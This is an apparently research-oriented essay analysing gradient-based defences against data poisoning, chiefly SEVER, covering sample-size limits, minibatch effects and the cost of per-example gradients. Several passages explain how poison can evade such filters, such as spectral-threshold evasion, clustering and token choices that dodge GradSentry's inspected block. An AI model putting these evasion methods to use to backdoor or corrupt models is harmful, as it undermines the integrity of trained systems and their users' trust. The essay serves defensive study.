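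The filter is more likely to delete clean examples whose gradients are unusual. For example, a rare but legitimate type of data might make up 1% of the clean examples and have gradients that lie 8σ from the rest in one direction. This group adds only 0.63σ² to the variance, so it is compatible with the covariance assumption. However, its members have scores of about 63σ², so each is about sixty times as likely to be removed as an example with a score of σ². Losing the whole group shifts the average gradient by just 0.08σ, which is a small error by the theorem's measure, but the model may then never learn to handle the group.

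No filter can avoid this problem if it uses only a limit on the variance of the clean gradients. Suppose 95% of the gradients in a dataset are at zero and 5% are at 4.6σ, which gives a variance of σ². The correct mean is 0.23σ if the 5% are rare clean examples, and zero if they are poison. Because the data are identical in both cases, any filter must give the same estimate, which is off by 0.11σ or more in at least one case. Doing better requires more information about the clean data, such as the shape of its tails.

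In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) derive a related limit for systems that learn from many users who honestly disagree. If F of N users are malicious, no algorithm can guarantee an error below F/(N − F) times the largest disagreement between honest users' preferred models. With 5 malicious users in 100, that is about 5% of the largest disagreement. They also object to removing outliers on ethical grounds, because in content moderation, where there is no clear ground truth, it can amount to ignoring the views of minorities.

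Removing a fixed share of the data, as SEVER did in its published tests, eliminates the cluster at 8.6σ but has a similar drawback. At 5% poison, the procedure from the ridge regression tests would remove 10% of the data. Suppose the clean gradients are Gaussian along u, and ignore the effect of retraining between rounds. A cluster at 1.7σ then has about 10% of the data farther out, all of it clean, so the filter removes only clean examples. The cluster survives and shifts the mean by about 0.09σ. That is much less than the 0.43σ shift from the cluster at 8.6σ, but the defender loses a tenth of the data, and with heavier tails the attacker could place the cluster farther out.

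Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found cases where a defence made a poisoned model worse. In one synthetic example, they tested TRIM, which repeatedly looks for the subset of the data with the lowest loss and trains on it. TRIM rejected several genuine points and none of the poison, and the resulting line was farther from the clean fit than the line with no defence. On real datasets they tested TRIM, SEVER and Huber regression, which limits the influence of large errors. Against the stealthiest poison, most of these defences gave linear models a higher test error than no defence did. Most also did not adequately protect feed-forward neural networks. However, some tests used more than 15% poison, far above the roughly 3% that SEVER's proof covers.

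### Whether poisoned data can produce such gradients

The cluster at 8.6σ is a set of gradient vectors, but an attacker who controls only data needs examples that produce those gradients. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that this restriction does not weaken the attacker in personalised federated learning, where each user has a local model and a penalty pulls it towards a shared global one. If a malicious user can drive the global model to a target by sending gradients that converge, the same user can bring it as close as desired to that target with a fixed dataset.

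In the proof, the malicious user picks a local model whose pull on the global model equals the limit of the malicious gradients, then supplies enough data labelled by that local model for the system to learn it. The proof requires convex losses, a constant learning rate and local PAC\* learning, which means that a user who provides enough honest data ends up with the local model that the data describe. Linear and logistic regression have this property.

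The theorem does not limit how much data is "enough", but a filter's guarantee depends on the attacker's share of the data. In linear regression, a single poisoned example can move the global model to any target, but with N users its features must grow in proportion to N and its label in proportion to N². A basic outlier check could flag such a point. To make the attack harder to detect, the attacker can replace that point with on the order of N² examples, all with features of ordinary size.

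Deep networks generally fail the local learning condition. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters without changing what the network computes, so data cannot determine a unique setting of the parameters. Farhadkhani and colleagues make an exception for tuning only the last layer on frozen features, provided the attacker can generate an input with any chosen internal representation. The SEVER paper's remedy of freezing the features therefore has a drawback, because it moves the problem closer to the setting where an attacker can do as much by controlling data as by controlling gradients.

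For full neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, started from malicious gradients and searched for images that would produce similar ones. Their attacker is unusually powerful because it knows the current weights, the update rule and the aggregation rule, and makes new poison at every training step. It does not see the clean batch, so it must estimate the clean gradients from similar data.

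A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers, far fewer than a typical network has parameters, so most gradient vectors do not correspond to any image. But the attacker only needs the poisoned images' gradients to have a suitable average. Five hundred poisoned images, 1% of CIFAR-10's training set, have about 1.5 million adjustable numbers in total, so the number of adjustable values alone does not rule out many attacks.

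With 1% poison and plain stochastic gradient descent, three of four training runs diverged, even though every poison was a valid image. The attack was much weaker under Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps, where 1% poison only delayed the best validation accuracy from epoch 4 to epoch 6 and lowered it from 67.1% to 66.3%. The attack needed more poison against vision transformers and did them less damage. It was also weaker when the poisons had to be small changes to real images. Attackers who could send gradients directly did more damage throughout, and at 1% they reduced the network to chance accuracy under both optimisers when there was no defence.

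Bouaziz and colleagues also tested MultiKrum, a defence that keeps the gradients closest to their neighbours. At 5% poison, their most effective attack evaded it and drastically reduced accuracy. This attack imitates an earlier one, Little is Enough, which moves each gradient coordinate away from the clean mean by a multiple of its standard deviation. MultiKrum kept about 91% of these poisons but rejected nearly all of those designed only to reverse the clean gradient.

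The experiment shows that images can imitate malicious gradients well enough to wreck a neural network, but not that they can evade a filter like SEVER's. Suppose the poisons shift each coordinate of the gradient by half a standard deviation, with clean variance spread equally over a million dimensions. The poisons are then 500σ from the mean, closer than a typical clean gradient at 1,000σ, so a rule based on distance keeps them. But they all lie in the same direction, and at 5% of the data they raise the variance there by nearly 12,000σ², far above the threshold of 4.47σ². *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, 2020) used gradient matching for a narrower goal, to make ImageNet networks misclassify chosen images.

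### Which models poisoned data can reach

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask how much poison it takes to make training end at chosen parameters w. The average gradient over the clean and poisoned data must be zero at w, so the poison must cancel the clean gradient there. In least-squares regression, any amount of poison, however small, is enough, because a single example can have an arbitrarily large gradient.

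Logistic regression is different because it limits how much each poison can cancel. Let w be the attacker's target parameters and t the example's margin, the model's score for the correct one of two classes. The inner product of w with the example's gradient is −t/(1 + eᵗ), which has no upper limit but never falls below about −0.28. If this inner product averages +0.28 over the clean examples, each poison can cancel at most one of them, so the attacker needs at least as many poisons as clean examples to make training end at w.

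For neural networks, the same calculation on the last layer gives only a necessary condition. Lu and colleagues applied it to target parameters they had produced by directly altering trained models, which lowered accuracy by 20 to 71 percentage points. The thresholds were between 0.98 and 2.48 times the amount of clean data. Those figures use the two-class formula, which matched the experiments better. The formula that is strictly valid for many classes gives thresholds about 4 times lower on the digit dataset MNIST and on CIFAR-10, and 11 times lower on TinyImageNet. The provable minimum is therefore roughly 10% to 60% of the clean data, still far more than most attackers control.

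An attacker who can't move a model all the way to the target can still lower its accuracy by moving it partway. Adding 3% poison lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 13.7 points. The thresholds therefore don't imply that small amounts of poison are harmless.

The filter adds another condition. Poison that makes the mixed average zero at w shifts the mean by the full length of the clean gradient there. With 5% poison and a threshold of 4.47σ², the poisoned data can pass the filter's test only where that length is at most 0.49σ, with σ taken at w. How much this rules out in a deep network again depends on the signal-to-spread ratio.

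Lu and colleagues also ran SEVER against their attack on MNIST, removing as many examples as the attacker had added. With 3% poison, a convolutional network lost 9.55 points of accuracy without a defence and 5.55 with SEVER. When they clipped the poisons to the range of the clean images, the network lost 5.87 points without a defence and 4.36 with SEVER. Clipping made the poison weaker but also harder to remove, reducing SEVER's benefit from 4 points to 1.5. With 10% poison, SEVER reduced the accuracy loss by 3.55 points out of 20.1 for unrestricted poison and by 1.18 out of 12.5 for clipped poison. Lu and colleagues did not design the clipping to evade SEVER, so an adaptive attacker might do better still.

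### Poisons designed to pass outlier tests

Optimising poison under the constraint that it passes a defence is older than these experiments. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested this approach against five common outlier detectors in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*. Their attacker knew the training procedure and saw the clean training data and the test data. None of the earlier attacks they tried got past the detectors.

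Adaptive poisoning attacks raised the test error of a linear support vector machine from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on film reviews, even though the defender removed 5% of each class, more than the 3% of poison that the attacker added. The poisons did not need a high loss under the final model, so discarding badly fitted examples was not a reliable remedy.

As part of the method, the attacker concentrated the poisons in a few places, because a detector that looks for isolated points does not flag a poison with several others beside it. For two-class support vector machines and logistic regression, Koh and colleagues proved that two distinct poisons, repeated as needed, can produce any model that a more varied set of the same size could, provided that the set of inputs the defence accepts is fixed and convex for each class. Other detectors measure distance from the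 centre of a class, which 3% of the data can hardly move. To evade them, the attacker kept every poison within the accepted distance.

One of the five detectors also used singular vectors, but almost in the opposite way to SEVER. It found the main directions of the input features and removed examples with a large component outside them, so a concentrated cluster could avoid removal by pulling those directions towards itself. SEVER removes examples that stand out along the main direction of the gradients, so a cluster that pulls this direction towards itself becomes easier to catch. This may partly explain why SEVER did much better on the Enron data when Diakonikolas and colleagues tested it on attacks from this work. Those attacks were strong, but they were adapted to the five detectors and not to SEVER.

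### When the spectral trace disappears

*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) proves that in some models poison can keep its full effect while one kind of spectral trace vanishes. The model is kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples. The paper uses it to model very wide neural networks. The attacker adds m nearly identical examples with a chosen label and later presents a triggered input at distance r from them. The proof assumes that these examples are tightly clustered and dominate the prediction at the triggered input.

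A poison adds a spike to the spectrum of input curvature, which describes how the loss bends as the input changes. The size of the spike is R times the square of the poison's effect on the prediction. For a Gaussian-shaped kernel of width ℓ, R = r²/ℓ⁴, where r is the distance between the poisons and the triggered input. With ℓ = 1, poisons at r = 1 have 61% of the effect they would have at r = 0, and R is 1. At r = 0.1, they have 99.5% of that effect, and R is only 0.01. Moving the poisons closer to the triggered input therefore makes the attack stronger and the spike much smaller. With a linear kernel, R does not shrink in this way, so moving the poisons closer does not make them harder to detect.

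Granziol also trained deep residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and found a similar lag. As the share of poison increased, the attack began to succeed before the main direction of input curvature aligned with the trigger. Penalising the model's sensitivity to its inputs weakened the poison, but Granziol proves for the kernel model that this penalty also reduces the capacity to fit the data.

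SEVER uses gradients with respect to parameters. In kernel regression, the gradient of a training example is its prediction error times its feature vector. Neither depends on how close the poison is to the triggered input, so that closeness does not hide it from SEVER. But a poison that the model fits well has a small gradient wherever the triggered input lies. Under Granziol's assumptions, if the model would otherwise predict about zero at the cluster, the error left on each poison is a fraction c/(c + km) of its label, where m is the number of copies, k is the kernel's value for a poison with itself, and c is the ridge penalty times the number of examples. The attack's effect is km/(c + km) of its maximum. With nine copies and k = c, the attack reaches 90% of its maximum effect, while the error on each poison is only 10% of its label. For a clean example with no near neighbours, the error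 is 50% of its label, so the poisons have smaller gradients than isolated clean examples.

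## When there are fewer examples than parameters

The clusters in the previous section had to stay below a threshold set as a multiple of σ². A filter can only measure the variance of the gradients it has, which can differ from σ² by a factor of thousands when there are far fewer gradients than model parameters.

### How many examples the proof asks for

In Proposition 2.2 of *Sever*, Diakonikolas and colleagues show that the theorem's two conditions hold with high probability given on the order of d/ε examples, up to logarithms and the scale of the gradients. For a small image classifier with 1.7 million parameters and 1% poison, d/ε is 170 million. This is 3,400 times the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

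The factor d comes from a covering argument. For a single parameter setting and direction, the chance that n clean examples mislead the defender by more than the theorem allows shrinks exponentially in nε. But the conditions must hold in all directions and at all parameter settings, and a fine enough grid of either has a number of points exponential in d. The chances of failure add up over all these points, so nε has to exceed a multiple of d before their sum is small.

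The formal version in the appendix multiplies the required number of images by L²/σ², where L is the greatest distance of any clean gradient from the average. If clean gradients have variance σ² in each of d directions, a typical one lies σ√d from the average, so this factor is at least d. The requirement is then at least d²/ε, or roughly 300 trillion images.

These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and SEVER's experiments worked with far fewer examples. The Enron data had fewer training messages than features. For linear regression, the paper's theorem assumes on the order of d⁵/ε² examples. With the 410 features of the drug-discovery data and 10% poison, that is about 10¹⁵, and SEVER did well with 3,084. Having fewer examples than the theorem assumes therefore doesn't show that the filter fails. It's more useful to ask which condition no longer holds and what the defender loses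 as a result.

The condition on the average fails first. The average of n gradients with variance σ² in every direction is about σ√(d/n) away from the true mean. In the CIFAR-10 example this distance is 5.8σ, but the theorem allows only σ√ε, or 0.1σ.

That error comes from the ordinary gap between a training set and the distribution behind it, not from poison, and people train networks successfully despite it. A defender can adopt the weaker aim of keeping the filtered average close to the average over the clean training examples. Diakonikolas and colleagues take this step in their proof for logistic regression and support vector machines. They replace the expected loss with the clean training loss, so the condition on the average holds trivially and SEVER returns an approximate critical point of the clean training loss. They then need a separate argument, which relies on convexity, to extend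 the result to the expected loss.

The mean-shift inequality also holds here, because it follows algebraically for any set of gradients. The sample-size problem remains only for the variance threshold.

### Stability

Robust statistics has a name for what the clean data must provide. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2020), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, call a set of points (ε, δ)-stable if two things stay true after anyone removes any ε share of it:

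- the mean of the remaining points lies within σδ of the true mean;
- their variance in every direction lies within σ²δ²/ε of σ².

They write that every known algorithm for robust mean estimation uses this condition or a variant of it. A guarantee of order σ√ε requires δ of order √ε. The condition is needed because, if the mean depends heavily on a few clean points, an attacker can shift it just by replacing them, without adding anything that looks like an outlier.

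Suppose there are 100 clean gradients with variance σ² in each of 1.7 million directions. Each is about 1,304σ long (the square root of 1.7 million, times σ), and any two are nearly at right angles. Removing one moves the average by about 13σ. At ε = 0.01 the condition allows a shift of only about 0.1σ, so the set is far from stable.

*A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* assumes a version of stability that looks easier to satisfy because it is defined relative to the sample's own mean and top eigenvalue. According to the paper, the condition holds when the sample is large enough, but with the paper's constants it holds for a sample of any size. The paper allows at most one poisoned vector in twelve and considers removing up to five times that share, or 5/12 of the clean points. By the mean-shift inequality, this moves the sample mean by at most 0.85 of the sample's standard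 deviation, and the assumption permits √20, about 4.5. The limit on the variance is just as loose. However, the resulting bound is in units of the sample's standard deviation, which for the 100 gradients above is about 131 times the true σ.

### The top eigenvalue of a small sample

The factor of 131 comes from counting directions. Once centred, 100 gradients span at most 99 directions. Their total variance is still about 1.7 million σ², and all of it has to fit into those 99, so each gets about 17,000σ². For Gaussian data the largest sample eigenvalue is approximately

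σ²(1 + √(d/n))²

which here gives about 17,300σ². The true value is σ² in every direction. Clean data alone produces this, without any outliers.

Anderson and Phillips (2025) prove an upper limit of this form in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*. In the example here, the limit implies that the eigenvalue is below about 21,000σ² with 97% probability. They also test the usual filter, which ignores the effect and stops when the top eigenvalue falls below 1 + 3ε log(1/ε), or 1.7 at 10% contamination (in units where σ = 1). With 200 points in 500 dimensions, clean data has a top eigenvalue near 6.7, so the filter keeps deleting good points. Its error was 17.06, compared with 2.74 for the plain average with the corrupted points left in. With a threshold that includes the √(d/n) term, the error fell to 1.69, close to the 1.58 that sampling error alone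 would cause.

So the corrected filter works, at least on roughly Gaussian data and against attacks that don't adapt to it. But an attacker who knows the new threshold can add much more variance without exceeding it. The table shows what 1% poison can do to a model with 1.7 million parameters and equal variance in every direction, even if the defender knows the clean top eigenvalue exactly and sets the threshold there.

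| Examples filtered together | Clean top eigenvalue | Shift that leaves no trace | Ceiling on the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17,300σ² | 1.15σ | 13.2σ |
| 50,000 | 47σ² | 0.24σ | 0.69σ |
| 170 million | 1.2σ² | 0.03σ | 0.11σ |

The last column gives the upper bound from the mean-shift inequality, with the clean top eigenvalue as the threshold. When n is below d, an attacker with exact control of the gradients can reach this bound. The clean sample has zero variance in all but n − 1 directions, so an attacker who has seen it can pick a zero-variance direction and put every poison at the same point along it. In the first row, the only poison is 1,320σ long and at right angles to all the clean gradients. Each clean gradient is also about that long and nearly at right angles to the others, so the batch alone doesn't reveal which gradient is the poison.

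Checking only the lengths of gradients would allow a shift of ε√d·σ, or 13σ, so the filter adds nothing in the first row. When d is much larger than n, the filter's advantage over a length check is about the square root of the number of poisons it processes together. This is because the filter detects gradients that point in similar directions, and a single poison has no others to match. The second row has 500 poisons, and the filter's ceiling there is 19 times lower than the length check's.

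The third column is for an attacker with less control, whose poisons have the same random spread as clean gradients plus a common shift in one direction. Random-matrix theory gives a sharp threshold for this case, called the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché. In a large Gaussian sample, a planted direction changes the top eigenvalue only if it adds more than σ²√(d/n) of variance. Below that, the top eigenvalue stays where it would be for clean data, and its eigenvector contains almost no information about the attack. A cluster of poisons at distance D from the clean mean adds ε(1 − ε)D² of variance, so the poison can shift the overall mean by about √ε·(d/n)^(1/4)·σ without changing the top eigenvalue, and no choice of filter threshold on that eigenvalue will detect it.

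I think the limit in the second row is still tolerable. A filter that sees all of CIFAR-10 at once limits the shift to 0.69σ, about seven times the limit with unlimited data. But with a billion parameters and the same 50,000 images, the limit rises to about 14σ.

### Effective rank in place of dimension

A good reply to this argument is that real gradients don't vary equally in every direction. If most of the variance lies in a few directions, the remaining millions hardly matter. The natural replacement for d is then the effective rank, the ratio r needed for the earlier noise-scale estimates.

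Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia prove that the replacement is legitimate for estimating a mean. Their error bound has a sampling term of order σ√(r log r / n) beside the usual σ√ε, and d doesn't appear except through r. If the defender first sorts the examples at random into buckets, averages each bucket, and filters the averages, the logarithm goes away as well. (The buckets have to be small. With ten examples in each and 1% poison, about 10% of the buckets are contaminated, and removing a bucket discards its clean members too.)

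*On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients* (2022) reports that the eigenvalues of the gradient covariance follow a power law, but the size of r depends on the exponent. For 1.7 million parameters, r is about 15 if the k-th eigenvalue is 1/k times the largest, and about 2,600 if it is 1/√k times the largest.

Bathula and Joshi (2026), in *Fisher Rank Inflation*, measured a quantity similar to r. They trained image classifiers, computed centred per-example gradients for up to 4,096 training images, and took the exponential of the entropy of the normalised eigenvalues. This measure is an upper bound on r, and it peaked at about 29 on CIFAR-10 with clean labels.

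With r = 29, the sampling problem nearly disappears. The top eigenvalue of the sample covariance of 100 clean gradients would be about 2.4σ² instead of 17,300σ², and the ceiling on the shift at 1% poison would fall from 13.2σ to 0.15σ. Filtering would need around r/ε = 2,900 examples, or perhaps 10,000 with the logarithmic factor, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

I think this reply is largely right about the sampling effect, but it has several gaps.

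The measurement covers only the last layer. For a whole network, r is at most the sum of the layers' effective ranks, because the traces add and the network's top eigenvalue is at least as large as any layer's. If each of eighteen layers had an effective rank of 29, r could be as high as 522 and r/ε about 52,000, slightly more than the number of training images in CIFAR-10. Nobody seems to have published r for a full network.

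Small samples make r hard to measure, since the effective rank of a sample can't exceed the number of examples in it. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) estimated gradient covariances for several language models. For the largest ones, it used only 200 samples and found that about 100 directions held 95% of the variance. The top directions weren't stable when the data was split in half, and the paper does not treat those figures as properties of the models. The paper studies hidden states, not weights, but the same caution applies.

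The effective rank also changes during training and with the quality of the labels. Bathula and Joshi found that it rises while a network memorises wrong labels and falls afterwards. The peak grew from 29 with clean labels to 97 when 60% were wrong. They also ranked examples by how much each one raised the effective rank. When a ResNet-18 was trained with half the labels wrong, 95 of the top 100 examples were mislabelled, compared with about 50 expected by chance. Random mislabelling therefore adds variance mostly in weak directions, while SEVER checks the strongest one. Because the errors were random, these results are weak evidence about coordinated attacks. However, a defender who measures r on a noisy dataset may get a number several times too high.

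A low effective rank can also hurt the defender. Concentrating the same total variance in fewer directions doesn't reduce the sampling error of the average, √(trace/n), but it does increase σ. A trace of 1.7 million gives a σ of 1 when spread over 1.7 million directions and 242 when concentrated in 29. With 29 directions, the ceiling of 0.15σ is about 37 in the original units, against 13 when the variance was spread out. The theorem's guarantee looks better because it is measured in units of σ, which has grown. With r = 29 and the noise scale of 20,000 images used earlier for an image classifier, the bound becomes vacuous at about 0.15% poison.

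Finally, the result by Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia is about one fixed distribution, so it applies only to gradients at a parameter setting chosen without looking at the sample. SEVER computes gradients at parameters it has just fitted to the sample, so its proof also had to cover every parameter setting. A low effective rank r removes d only from the grid of directions. An overparameterised network can fit every training example. Its average gradient on the clean training data is then zero, but its gradient on new data need not be, whatever r is.

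### Minibatches

Networks train on minibatches, which are small random subsets of the data, so a filter that runs at every step can use only one batch at a time. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a batch of 128 contains 1.28 poisoned examples on average, but the number varies a good deal from batch to batch.

| Poisons in the batch | Share of the batch | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 28% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 36% |
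| 2 | 1.6% | 23% |
| 3 | 2.3% | 10% |
| 4 or more | 3.1% or more | 4% |

A filter that removes a fixed share of each batch therefore deletes clean images from some batches and misses poisons in others. Suppose it removes two examples per batch and always ranks poisons above clean images. Over one pass through CIFAR-10 (391 batches), it would delete about 425 of the 500 poisons and about 355 clean images. The other 75 or so poisons would get through in batches that contain three or more. The last row also lies outside the range that SEVER's proof covers.

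A variance test works better here, because it doesn't require knowing how many poisons are present. The uneven spread of poisons across batches also tightens the bound slightly, because √ε averages 0.082 over these batches, compared with 0.1 if ε were a constant 1%.

Small batches weaken the filter more than uneven variance among the clean gradients does. Even if the variance were σ² in each of 1.7 million directions, the sample covariance of 128 clean gradients would have a top eigenvalue of about 13,500σ², and 1% poison could shift the average by about 12σ. More than a third of batches would contain only one poisoned example, leaving no cluster for the filter to find.

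Pooling batches would help in this case. A defender could collect the gradients from 100 consecutive batches, subtract each batch's average so that the model's movement between steps doesn't add variance, and filter all 12,800 gradients together. This would lower the clean top eigenvalue to about 157σ² and the ceiling to 1.3σ. Pooling only works if poisoned gradients keep pointing in roughly the same direction while the parameters change, which seems plausible over a few steps and less so over hundreds. If r is really about 29, pooling helps little, because it lowers the ceiling only from about 0.15σ for a single batch to 0.11σ.

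Momentum, which most optimisers use, also pools gradients, but too late to act as a filter, because it averages batch averages that already include the poison. Averaging over recent steps cancels out the random part of the clean gradients but leaves a steady bias from the poison unchanged.

In federated learning the server can do better, because it knows which user sent each gradient and can average each user's gradients over time before comparing users. With a momentum factor of 0.9, this reduces the noise in an honest user's gradient by a factor of about 4.4, as long as the noise is independent from step to step and the parameters move slowly. The σ in the bound shrinks by the same factor if honest users differ only by that noise. If their data differ in kind, their averages will still differ no matter how many steps the server averages over.

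A centralised trainer can't copy this directly, because each example normally appears once per pass and the model has changed a lot by the next pass. SEVER's original schedule avoids the problem by filtering the whole dataset at one parameter setting, between training runs.

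## The cost of per-example gradients and the substitutes for them

SEVER works on a matrix of gradients with one row per training example and one column per parameter. Standard training software never builds this matrix, although it computes nearly everything needed to do so.

Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector a by a weight matrix W. For each example, backpropagation works backwards from the loss to compute an error vector g, the gradient of that example's loss with respect to the layer's output. The example's gradient for W is the outer product gaᵀ, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is gᵢaⱼ. Training needs only the sum of these matrices over the batch. Multiplying the stacked errors by the stacked inputs computes that sum in one operation, without storing the separate matrices. In a language model, the same multiplication also sums over the tokens of each text, as Wang,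 Wang and colleagues describe in *FlashDP* (2025).

### Recovering and storing the gradients

The simplest way to get per-example gradients is to run backpropagation on one example at a time. This takes about as many arithmetic operations as a normal batch (Goodfellow, 2015, *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations*), but it runs far more slowly because it loses the parallelism of batch operations. Vectorised differentiation recovers some of the speed by running many batches of size one in parallel. *Not All Unlabeled Data are Equal* (2020), which learns weights for training examples, uses it for convolutional layers. A third way is to store each layer's inputs and errors and multiply them separately for each example. *Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) does this with batched matrix multiplications.

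Batch normalisation causes problems for all three because it rescales each example using statistics of the whole batch, so one example's loss depends on the others.

Storing the results is the bigger problem. For a network with 1.7 million parameters, each gradient takes 6.8 MB in 32-bit numbers, so the gradients for all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images take 340 GB. That fits on a disk but not in the memory of an 80 GB GPU. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each gradient takes 14 GB in 16-bit numbers, so even 5,000 fine-tuning examples would need 70 TB.

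Jiang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*, put a single example's gradient at more than 100 GB for a model with over 30 billion parameters. They also say that large-scale training software splits gradients across GPUs and can't supply a complete gradient for one example on demand. Their method, which hides which of two responses a person preferred, avoids the problem by randomly rescaling each example's loss. This works because the text alone determines the one direction that carries the private information, whereas a poisoning filter has to find its direction from the gradients.

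### Filtering without storing gradients

Most of the work on this problem comes from differentially private training, which limits the influence of any one example by clipping its gradient and adding noise. Clipping requires only the gradient's length. In a fully connected layer, one example's weight gradient is gaᵀ, where a is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, and the length of gaᵀ is the length of g times the length of a. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the length of the million-entry gradient can be computed from the 2,000 entries of g and a. The squared lengths for each layer add up to the squared length of the full gradient.

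Text is harder, because each example's gradient is a sum of outer products over its T tokens. The squared length is then

Σₜ Σᵤ (aₜ · aᵤ)(gₜ · gᵤ)

with both sums running over all tokens. Private training with this formula goes by the name of ghost clipping. It needs two T × T tables per example and layer, and *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) notes that at some point computing the full gradient becomes cheaper. For the largest linear layer of Llama 3.2 1B, with 8,192 × 2,048 weights, the two tables at 4,096 tokens have 34 million entries and the gradient itself has 17 million. Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, estimate the length from random projections instead, which cut peak memory for that layer by 39%.

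*Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (2026) points out that these methods also usually assume that squared gradient lengths add up across groups of parameters. Some language models use the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them. The gradient of that matrix is the sum of a part from each use, so its squared length includes twice the inner product of the two parts, which is missed by adding their squared lengths.

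Clipping as a poisoning defence requires only the length of each example's gradient. Hong and colleagues found that clipping gradients and adding noise halved the damage from random label-flipping but did little against a stronger indiscriminate attack. Lengths are not enough for SEVER, because a poisoned example whose gradient has an ordinary length can still stand out in one direction.

Per-coordinate variances don't help much either, although *BackPACK* (2019), a software package, can compute them without storing gradients. The 5% cluster at 8.6σ from earlier adds about 3.5σ² of variance in one direction. If that direction is spread evenly over 1.7 million coordinates, each coordinate's variance rises by about two millionths of σ².

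The filter needs projections, and these turn out to be cheaper than lengths. If V is the part of the chosen direction that belongs to this layer, an example's projection is

Σₜ gₜᵀ V aₜ

which has one term per token and no pairs. Summed over layers, it costs about as much as another forward pass. The average projection supplies the centring, the squared deviations are the scores, and the average score is the stopping test. To drop an example, the defender sets its loss to zero and repeats the backward pass, much as private training rescales losses to clip. Once the direction is known, everything else in the filter therefore needs one vector the size of the model and one number per example.

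The inner products between all pairs of examples are enough to compute every score without the direction itself, because the top eigenvector of their table, after centring, is proportional to the examples' projections. For CIFAR-10 the table takes 10 GB instead of 340 GB, and for a batch of 128 it has only 16,384 entries. The same layer-wise trick yields each inner product, but the defender must keep or recompute the inputs and errors for both examples. In the 8,192 × 2,048 layer above, storing them saves memory only for sequences of up to about 1,600 tokens.

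### Overhead in large models

Wang and colleagues measured four private training methods on GPT-2 large, which has 774 million parameters, using texts of 1,024 tokens on an 80 GB GPU. The table gives memory and speed as multiples of ordinary training.

| Method | How it handles gradients | Memory, batch of 2 | Speed, batch of 2 | Memory, batch of 4 | Speed, batch of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacus | Stores all of them | 1.23 | 0.56 | Out of memory | – |
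| GhostClip | Recomputes them | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| Book-keeping | Reuses intermediate results | 1.23 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| FlashDP | Processes them in small blocks | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

FlashDP trained Llama-13B on four GPUs at 90% of ordinary speed. But all four methods clipped each layer separately, so the software could finish with one layer before moving to the next. SEVER must add up an example's projection over all layers before it can decide whether to keep the example. Filtering this way at every step would probably take more compute than FlashDP, even without counting the compute needed to find the direction.

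Scoring a fine-tuning dataset once takes much less compute than filtering at every step. *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a filter for backdoored fine-tuning data, reports 20–50 milliseconds per example for a 7-billion-parameter model, so a million examples would take 6 to 14 hours on one GPU. The filter computes gradients for the output layer only. Full gradients might take two or three times as long, since a complete backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

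Pretraining runs, by contrast, use most of their text only once, so a single scoring pass with full gradients takes about as much compute as the training run.

### Inspecting part of the network

A defender can avoid most of this overhead by filtering on the gradients of a few parameters. The mean-shift inequality still holds for those parameters, and the filter still limits their gradient bias, but it doesn't limit the bias in the other parameters. If the whole network trains, the theorem then gives a point where the clean loss is nearly flat with respect to the inspected parameters but may be steep in every other direction.

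Last-layer gradients are the usual substitute. With 512 features and ten classes, each gradient has 5,120 entries, and the gradients for all of CIFAR-10 take about 1 GB. If the features are frozen, as in the remedy Diakonikolas and colleagues propose, the last layer is the whole trainable model and the theorem applies.

If the earlier layers train too, an attacker can change their gradients without changing the last-layer gradient. That gradient depends on an image only through its 512 features, so two images with the same features and label have the same last-layer gradient. An image has 3,072 pixel values, which leaves roughly 2,500 dimensions in which the attacker can make small changes to the image without affecting its features. The attacker can use those changes to try to align the gradients in earlier layers. It's unclear how much harm this allows, because the output error p − y scales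 the gradients in every layer, so a poison that the model already fits has little effect on any layer.

GradSentry cuts the output layer's gradient down further, keeping only the first eighth of the rows and the first eighth of the columns. For Llama-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 hidden features, this leaves about 2 million of the layer's 131 million entries. Each row belongs to one token, and the row for the correct next token contains the part of the gradient that raises that token's probability. An attacker could therefore keep this part out of the block by choosing a malicious output made of tokens from the other seven eighths of the vocabulary. The block would then reflect only the probability that the model wrongly gives to the first 4,000 tokens. Choosing the rows at random after the attacker has fixed the data would close this particular gap.

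How well a filter detects poison depends heavily on which weight matrix's gradients it inspects. Zhao and colleagues compared matrices using the F1 score, which combines the share of poisons caught with the share of flagged examples that are poison. With their automatic threshold, the output layer scored 99.8% and the best low-rank adapter matrix about 27%. Several early and middle layers scored 18.2%, the same as flagging every example when 10% are poisoned. Their filter scores each example by how evenly its own gradient spreads over directions, so the comparison doesn't carry over directly to SEVER.

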